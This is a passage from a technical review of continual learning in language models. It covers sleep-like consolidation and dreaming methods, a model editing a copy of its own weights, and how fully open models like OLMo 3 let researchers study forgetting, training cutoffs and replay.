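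The researchers see two weaknesses in Hope. Passing knowledge along the chain adds no capacity, and the model can still forget when all the blocks change at once, as they would at token 10,000 in the example. They propose saving the knowledge stored in a block before overwriting it.

While awake, the model processes new text and its fast memories adapt. Sleep begins whenever a block is due for an update, which depends on how much text the model has processed, not on whether it is idle. The program first calculates the block's new weights without applying them. It then adds a small set of parameters, called an expert, to the next slower block. Each block is a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses which of several sub-networks to use for each token. The new expert consists of two thin matrices, as in LoRA.

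The program now compares two versions of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is the model before the update. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert, but the fast block's temporary experts are empty. The program trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher. It then applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary experts for reuse.

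In the Lisbon example, the first sleep comes at token 1,000. It saves the fast block's existing knowledge, and the update then writes Marta Reis's name into that block. The next update, at token 2,000, could weaken the name, so a new expert in the middle block learns to preserve it. At token 5,000 the middle block is due for an update, and the same procedure copies the name into the slow block.

The training signal, which the paper calls knowledge seeding, has two parts. For the first, the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, much as in Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the knowledge but imitated the teacher poorly. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the student sees the start of a text written by the teacher and tries to complete it:

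reward = γ · same meaning + (1 − γ) · similarity in wording

A separate frozen model gives a score of 1 if the two completions have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other is divided by the length of the longer one, and similarity is 1 minus the result. Similarity counts as zero if the texts differ too much. If both completions are 20 tokens long and differ by 5 edits, their similarity is 0.75. If they also have the same meaning and γ is 0.5, the reward is 0.875.

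The teacher generates the training text, so this stage is a form of self-generated replay and needs no stored documents. Like Learning without Forgetting, it can also bring back outdated facts. At the first sleep after the model reads about a new governor, the teacher is still more likely to name the old one, so the text it generates about the governor would teach the new expert the old name.

Capacity is also still limited. The slowest block has no slower block to pass its experts to, so they accumulate. The program reserves space for new experts in advance and switches it on when needed, so a model that kept learning would eventually run out of space.

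### Dreaming and what it adds

In the second stage of sleep, called dreaming, the model generates its own training text. Given a task, such as a passage and questions about it, the model generates several texts with the passage in its context. During generation, each router also picks a random expert, which is meant to bring in unrelated knowledge and reveal new connections. The program keeps the texts with the highest gradient-based scores, plus a few random ones for variety.

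It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each text it kept. If the copy does better on the task, the text gets a reward of 1; otherwise it gets 0. The model learns to write more texts like the successful ones. The reward requires a way to score answers, although the paper describes the process as self-improvement without human supervision.

Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also learns to write its own training material. The main test of new knowledge followed SEAL's set-up and measured how many questions about Wikipedia passages the model could answer without seeing the passages. In the harder version, the model trained on 200 passages in one run and was tested on 974 questions.

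| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming. Without it, the model with four memory levels gained 3.8 points from one passage, compared with 17.0 for the full method. This fits the earlier results of EntiGraph and Active Reading, which also trained models on varied rewritings. The full method beats SEAL by 2.2 points for one passage and 3.0 for 200. With 974 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the evidence that it improves on SEAL is modest. The test covers only new facts and does not measure what the model forgot while learning them.

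On ARC, the set of abstract puzzles rather than the science questions of the same name, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 80% of the time with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so these rates represent 32 and 29 successes out of 40. The team had excluded puzzles that the model could not solve under standard settings.

The consolidation stage on its own also improved mathematical reasoning. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 73.8% to 79.2%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 76.6%. Without the added parameters, consolidation reached 78.2%, and the parameters also added about a point on two other contests. There is little reason to expect a larger gain on reasoning tests, since the added parameters are meant to protect old knowledge.

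### The cost of sleeping

Ordinary fine-tuning was four times as efficient as sleep for the same number of training steps. Behrouz and colleagues argue that sleep is still more efficient for a given result, because fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same scores on the three contests. In their main comparison, though, fine-tuning for 100 steps lowered at least one contest score at each model size, so matching sleep's scores must have required a different or much longer run.

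These figures are for mathematics, not for learning facts. For facts, teaching the model to dream is likely to take most of the compute, because the program has to fine-tune and test a separate copy of the model for every dream it keeps.

### Missing comparisons with replay

Neither paper compares its method with well-tuned replay of old text. Their standard baseline for reducing forgetting is EWC, but in Apple's monthly updates, EWC preserved performance on old web text less well than replay did. A more informative comparison would be an ordinary model trained on the same generated text, using a KL penalty as Marek and colleagues did. If that worked as well, the chain of blocks and the new experts would be unnecessary.

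The longest sequences are also hard to interpret. The language test involved only two languages, and the 200 passages formed a single update. Hope handled texts of up to 10 million tokens in BABILong, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a long document. A block that changes every 2,000 tokens would update 5,000 times in such a text. But the researchers had first fine-tuned Hope for this task, and the score measures how well the model remembers the document, not whether it retains what it knew before.

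The largest models in either paper have 8 billion parameters, and the team converted them from existing models. The largest Hope model trained from scratch used only 77 training tokens per parameter, far fewer than is usual for published models of its size. Large-scale use would also raise a problem because a provider normally serves many people from one copy of the weights. If processing text changes those weights, the provider must keep separate fast blocks for each user or accept that one person's text may affect another's answers.

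No outside group appears to have published a reproduction of either paper's results. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) borrows the idea of memories that update at several speeds, but implements it as two stores of past prompts and responses. In a test, 47.7% of 310 prompts matched an entry in the stores. Such matches can save computation, but the model's weights never change, so the test doesn't show whether Hope forgets less.

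### What biological sleep explains

In Behrouz and colleagues' account, the hippocampus quickly stores the day's experiences, and the neocortex gradually learns general knowledge from them. During slow-wave sleep, the brain replays recent activity and transfers some of it from the hippocampus to the neocortex. The two speeds are useful because writing every experience straight into long-term memory would risk damaging what was already there. The paper compares consolidation to slow-wave sleep, dreaming to REM sleep, and the clearing of temporary experts to the pruning of connections between brain cells.

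The brain and the model consolidate memories differently, and the difference matters for forgetting. According to the same account, the brain spreads a consolidated memory more widely across the neocortex, while the model confines it to one small new expert and freezes the rest. A token count also triggers the model's sleep, and training rewards dreams that improve its test scores. The idea that REM sleep helps the brain try out future situations is only a hypothesis.

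Biology also gives no reason to prefer this method to simpler ones, since dreaming had already inspired methods that replay past experience.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tried a different way to change weights outside ordinary training, one that uses no gradients. They gave Qwen3.5 27B its graded answers to mathematics practice problems, along with tools for reading and editing a copy of its weights. The model diagnosed its failures, wrote code to change the copy and tested the result. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, mainly because fewer answers ran out of tokens.

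The experiment shows that a model can find a useful change to its weights using only the kind of computation that normal use requires. It does not show continual learning. The model submitted an edit in only three of eight sessions, and every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The best edit raised one type of internal setting by the same amount in many layers, which helped the model finish its answers but taught it no new facts.

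## What open checkpoints and training data make it possible to study

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, but the weights don't show which facts its training text contained or what text a developer should replay to protect them. Without that information, the team that updated six open models had to assume a cutoff date for Qwen3, and Marek and colleagues replayed OLMo 3's training data in place of Llama's, which Meta keeps private. Researchers can run more direct tests on a model whose developer also publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

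### Open-weight and fully open models

OLMo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Heineman (2026), a researcher there, writes that a fully open model includes the weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, code to reproduce the training, and documentation. An open-weight release usually includes only the weights and a technical report. Users can access a closed model only through an interface that returns its answers.

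Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases of base models against 24 requirements for disclosing how developers pretrained them. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.1. Access to data and code determined both a model's group and some of its score, which explains part of the gap. The specific disclosures matter more for updating than these averages do. Of the open-weight releases, 23 gave the amount of training text, but none gave an adequate breakdown by subject.

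Newer models are not reliably more open. Openness scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in 6. OLMo 3 met 17 requirements, the same number as OLMo 2, but no longer earned credit for disclosing the compute used in final training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls it "open-washing" when developers take credit for openness without releasing what outsiders need to study a model.

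Pythia, released in 2023, was an early series built for studying how models change during training. Its checkpoints run from the first training step to step 143,000. OLMo 2 extended the approach to models with up to 32 billion parameters and added a separate mid-training stage. It has a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, which makes it easier to see when a model learned or forgot something. At least two more fully open models appeared in 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.8 billion for each token, and includes checkpoints from every major stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with all its training datasets and its major intermediate checkpoints.

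### The three base stages of OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained in three stages: pretraining, mid-training and long-context extension. The last stage increases the amount of text the models can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

| Stage | Tokens, 7B model | Tokens, 32B model | Training text | Learning rate, 7B model |
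|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 76% web pages, 14% scientific PDFs, 7% code, 3% other | 0.0003 to 0.00003 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | Two runs of 100 billion, averaged | 32% web pages and PDFs, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 14% reasoning and instructions | 0.00021 to 0 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 100 billion | 66% mid-training text, 34% long documents | 0.00021 to 0 |

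For each stage, Ai2 published the final model, the intermediate checkpoints and the training text. It also released the larger pools it drew that text from, which contain 9 trillion, 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens. Ai2 reconstructed the published training sets after the runs, but they contain every token the models trained on. The code and training logs are also public. The original training scripts run only on Ai2's internal system, so Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers* points outsiders to public versions.

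### Mid-training as a planned update

The second stage resembles the continued pretraining described in earlier sections. A model that has finished pretraining moves to a different mix of text, and its learning rate rises again. For the 7B model, the rate rises to about seven times its final pretraining value, without a gradual warm-up. By the published schedule, the model had last trained at that rate about 2 trillion tokens into pretraining.

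The stage also includes replay. About 27% of the mid-training text is high-quality web pages and PDFs from the pretraining sources, which Ettinger and colleagues kept to prevent too large a shift in the data. Ibrahim and colleagues chose a similar share, 25%, for their German update. The table shows average scores after each stage.

| Model | Stage completed | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers |
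|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| 7B | Mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| 7B | Long context | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| 32B | Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| 32B | Mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
| 32B | Long context | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 79.7 |

Mid-training improved every average, but the long-context stage lowered the models' mathematics scores by 5.4 and 8.3 points, although two thirds of its text came from the mid-training mix. Ettinger and colleagues had chosen that proportion after short trials with 10 billion tokens, in which using 66% long documents lowered a selection of general scores by 2.5 points and using 34% lowered them by 0.8. The final scores don't show whether the long documents, the raised learning rate or the change in context length caused the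 drop in mathematics. Since the checkpoints and text are public, another team could repeat the stage and change one of these at a time.

Comparing scores before and after mid-training does not by itself show whether an improvement came from the new text or just from further training. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), for example, OLMo 2 7B ranked the correct form first on 53% of test prompts before mid-training and on 64% after 5 billion more tokens, and either could explain the improvement.

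Ai2's own trials include a control for this. To test a dataset, the team usually trains one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens each of the dataset and web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. With multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions, the first copy scored 3.2 points higher than the second on MMLU but 1.2 points lower on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. In a shorter trial, two sets of worked reasoning raised the GSM8K score by 8.4 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.5. The comparison shows how scores change when a dataset replaces some of the web text, but measuring forgetting also requires the model's scores from before the trial.

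The trade-offs were larger in trials that used the full 100 billion tokens. A model trained on a mix without mathematics, code or reasoning text scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix. Leaving out questions and instructions instead raised the mathematics score to 60.8 but lowered the score for written answers from 73.1 to 65.9.

Mid-training is a less useful analogue for updating a model on news, because it mainly teaches skills and formats, and only about 5% of its text comes from a new web crawl (September 2024 to June 2025). The crawl still provides a natural test, since pretraining stopped at the end of 2024 and a scientific result first published in spring 2025 should therefore be new to the model when mid-training begins.

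### Checking what is new and replaying what is old

When the training text is available, a researcher can search it for a fact before teaching the fact to the model. If the search finds nothing, a correct answer after the update is better evidence that the model learned the fact from the update. The model's failure to answer beforehand is weaker evidence that the fact was new to it, because Zheng and colleagues found that a model can hold facts it no longer produces. A search can still miss a paraphrase, and a model may sometimes infer a fact that no document states.

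Public training data also lets researchers replay text the model actually trained on. Thede and colleagues had only substitute text for Qwen. With OLMo 3, a researcher can replay some of the original training documents, then test the model on others from the same training set. Comparing this with replay text the model generates itself would show which subjects the generated text leaves out.

Open data can also reveal test questions that leaked into training. Ettinger and colleagues found complete sets of test questions in existing datasets and removed all the matches they could find from the mid-training text. Scores on DROP, a reading test, were substantially lower without the leaked material. If an update lowers a score on leaked questions, the model may have forgotten memorised answers without losing the underlying skill. However, leaks don't always raise scores. GSM8K had leaked completely,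 and the model did better on it without the leaked copies.

### Why a stated cutoff can be wrong

A model whose training sources end at different times has no single cutoff date. In OLMo 3, the main web collection runs to 31 December 2024, but the Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023 and the arXiv papers stop in April 2023. The small web crawl added in mid-training runs to June 2025.

Even the date of a single source may not match its effective cutoff, the date of the version that a model predicts best. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data for copies of Wikipedia articles and found that more than 80% were versions from before 2023, the year of the official copy. Old versions can remain even when Wikipedia's own site is removed, because other sites republish its articles. A model trained only on RefinedWeb, a web dataset that excludes Wikipedia's site, best matched versions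 of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020.

Deliberately repeating recent text can make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its official copy of Wikipedia three times, which helps explain why Pythia's effective cutoff matches the date of that copy. A second version of Pythia, trained on the Pile without duplicates, has an earlier effective cutoff. A developer may therefore need to repeat current pages so that they outweigh the old versions that remain in the data.

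When Ai2 found near-identical web pages, it kept the most recently crawled one. This should favour newer facts, but a recently crawled page can still be an old copy. Ai2 also deduplicated 32 portions of the data separately, so versions in different portions could all survive. The official Wikipedia and Wikibooks text makes up only 0.04% of the pretraining mix. Researchers can count the versions in the data to see which dominate, as Cheng and colleagues did for RedPajama.

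Outsiders must infer a closed model's training cutoff from its answers. *LLMLagBench* places Grok-4's cutoff no earlier than late 2024, because accuracy drops and refusals rise sharply on questions about events from that time. But post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

An error in a model's stated training cutoff distorts measurements of forgetting. If the stated cutoff is December 2023 but the model learned little about that year, questions about 2023 are treated as tests of old knowledge even though many of the answers are new to the model. When an update teaches it those answers, the gains can hide losses on older facts.

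### Using checkpoints to vary the length of pretraining

Intermediate checkpoints let researchers apply the same update after different amounts of pretraining, as in the OLMo-1B experiments on fine-tuning. Checkpoints are available from throughout OLMo 3's training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from pretraining, 12 from mid-training and 9 from long-context extension.

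An early checkpoint from a long training run differs from a model trained in a shorter, completed run. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints performed worse, partly because their learning rate had not yet decayed. An update could therefore affect an early checkpoint and the final model differently even if the length of pretraining had no effect.

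Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling the learning rate. To compare checkpoints of different ages, *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued training them all at the same fixed rate. This equalises the learning rate during the update, but not during the earlier training.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints along the way. It then decayed the learning rate to zero over 5 billion tokens from each checkpoint and applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is the design needed to separate the effect of more pretraining from that of a longer decay. The study was about reasoning, but researchers could use the same design to measure forgetting. They would need a much longer run, because this one's 200 billion tokens come to only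 about 200 per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to fine-tune worse at about 2,500 tokens per parameter.

OLMo 3 is less suitable for this experiment because its learning rate follows a cosine curve and falls during almost all of pretraining. A researcher who needs a checkpoint with a high learning rate has to use an early one, which lacks the later training.

Checkpoints can also be used to measure how noisy a test is. Ai2 scored the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B, whose abilities should have been nearly constant, and used the variation in their scores to choose tests. It dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between the more common and the less common answer. This supports the suspicion that Gemma's jump on BoolQ in the six-model update was not a gain in ability.

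### Restarting a run and changing one thing

Restarting training cleanly from a checkpoint requires the optimiser state as well as the weights. For AdamW, the usual optimiser, this state includes running averages of past gradients and their squares. Without it, the first steps after a restart differ from those of an uninterrupted run, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the new text.

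OLMo 2's published files include the optimiser state. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), researchers restored it for the 7B model at step 925,000, continued training on the original text with the original learning rate schedule, and mixed in new documents for 100 steps. Files meant only for running a model usually omit the optimiser state, so anyone repeating the experiment with OLMo 3 would need to check that the chosen checkpoint includes it.

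In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used such a restart to measure how long a model retains information from a single document. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add. Before training, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's data and replaced 156 documents that overlapped with that data. They then repeated the 1B model's 50-billion-token mid-training, replacing 0.135% of the original tokens with the chosen documents. Ai2's original run, which used the same data order, served as the control.

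For each document, they calculated

gain = average log-probability per token in the new run − the same average in Ai2's run

and then subtracted the gain of the document left out from that of its partner. One exposure to an unseen document had an average effect of 0.022, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The subtraction is essential. Scientific papers that the team had left out gained 0.042 from the other papers in the run, more than the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own inclusion.

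Documents added in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of mid-training. Post-training weakened the effect much less, leaving 89% of the average effect. For papers that appeared up to 32 times, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of exposures. The effect is measured by how well the model predicts a document's wording, so these results don't show how long it could answer questions about the contents.

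The table summarises how access affects research on updating. The last column applies to OLMo 3, with the limits described above.

| Question | Interface only | Open weights | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the model's knowledge end? | Estimate from dated questions | Also compare perplexity on dated texts | Also count the versions in the training data |
| Does an update cause forgetting? | Only if the provider offers training, and only from outputs | Yes, including changes inside the model | Yes, with tests on known training text |
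| Was a fact new to the model? | Infer from answers | Infer from answers and probabilities | Search the training text |
| Does replay of the original data help? | No | Only with substitute or generated text | Yes |
| Does longer pretraining matter? | No | Only by comparing different finished models | Compare checkpoints from one run |
| Can training restart where it stopped? | No | Rarely, since the optimiser state is usually missing | Yes, if the files include it |
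| How does an update compare with retraining? | No | Not with the original data | Yes, for those who can pay |

### Why developers withhold their data

Copyright is one reason developers keep training data secret. A developer that publishes its training text distributes copies of other people's work and gives the owners evidence for a lawsuit. For its own crawls, Ai2 followed websites' instructions for crawlers and avoided paywalls. It also wrote new versions of some mathematics datasets whose licences were too restrictive. These steps reduce the legal risk, but a site owner who allows crawling has not necessarily agreed to republication.

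Secrecy also makes it hard for an author to prove that a developer used a particular work. Even with Ai2's matching run for comparison, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of the documents they had added, using one threshold for all subjects and allowing 1% false alarms. Stricter statistical methods raised this to 31% at best. Whole collections were easier to detect, since 13 matched pairs were enough for a reliable test. But that test needs a closely matched model trained without the documents, which outsiders cannot produce for a closed model.

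Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing raw web text, because others may keep copies after the developer removes someone's details. Ai2 used language models to find sensitive personal information in its PDFs and removed 4.9% of the documents at that step, but no such filter will catch everything. Withholding the data does not fully protect people either. Islam and Zaman note that researchers have recovered personal information from models' outputs. Still, a searchable dataset would expose far more personal information with much less effort.

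Cheng and colleagues say many developers keep their data private because of competition. Choosing and cleaning text is expensive, and a rival could copy the result. Ai2 argues on its *OLMo 2* page that others need more than open weights to study and build on a model. That is a good argument for public funding of open models, but it offers a company little reason to give up an advantage.

The last concern is misuse. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* quotes a prediction that within a few years everyone will see that open-sourcing AI is "just not wise". A full recipe could help someone retrain a model with dangerous material that the developer had filtered out, and early checkpoints lack the refusals taught in post-training. For a model of OLMo 3's size, full openness probably adds little risk, because stronger open-weight models are already public. The argument for secrecy is stronger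 for the most capable models. Apertus 1.5 requires users to accept a policy before downloading its final models. This lets the developer send them updates, but it cannot stop someone who ignores the policy.

Developers could support much of this research without publishing everything. They could give a separate cutoff date for each source, which would reveal little of commercial value. They could also offer a search tool that shows whether a passage appears in the training data. If they released a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays, along with its optimiser state, researchers could restart training cleanly even if the data stayed private. Researchers would still need the training text for true replay and for a fair comparison with a retrained model.

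### Limits of open models as evidence

Fully open models are smaller and weaker than the leading closed ones. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes OLMo 3 as behind the frontier and valuable mainly for its transparency. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a launch post by a member of the project, argues that open models also have to compete on performance, not just reproduce what others had 6 to 12 months earlier. Performance matters for research on forgetting because methods that protect a small model may work differently in one with more capacity.

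The OLMo 3 checkpoints may also come from training runs too short to show the decline that appeared in OLMo-1B. The 7B model was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter and the 32B model on about 170.

Most releases also contain only one full pretraining run per model, which makes small effects hard to distinguish from chance. The two mid-training runs of OLMo 3 32B differed only in the order of the data, yet their mathematics scores were 66.8 and 65.4. A method that appears to prevent a one-point drop in a single run may therefore have had no effect. Ai2 released three mid-training runs of OLMo 2 1B, so that model is better for measuring small differences.

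Retraining a model for comparison remains expensive even when its checkpoints and training data are public. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the original 32B reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. At the same price and the training speeds they report, pretraining the 7B model again would cost about $430,000, while updating it on 100 billion tokens would cost about $6,500. An academic group could therefore afford several updates but probably not the retrained model needed to evaluate them.

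*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines several experiments in a single pretraining run. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, using the same batches as Ai2's OLMo 2 1B except for the experimental changes. OLMo 2 1B had a longer learning rate schedule, so they resumed from its checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered the rate to zero as in their own run. This gave them a matching control without another full pretraining run. The approach works only if the experiments don't affect one another, which is hard to ensure in research on forgetting, where learning one thing can damage another.
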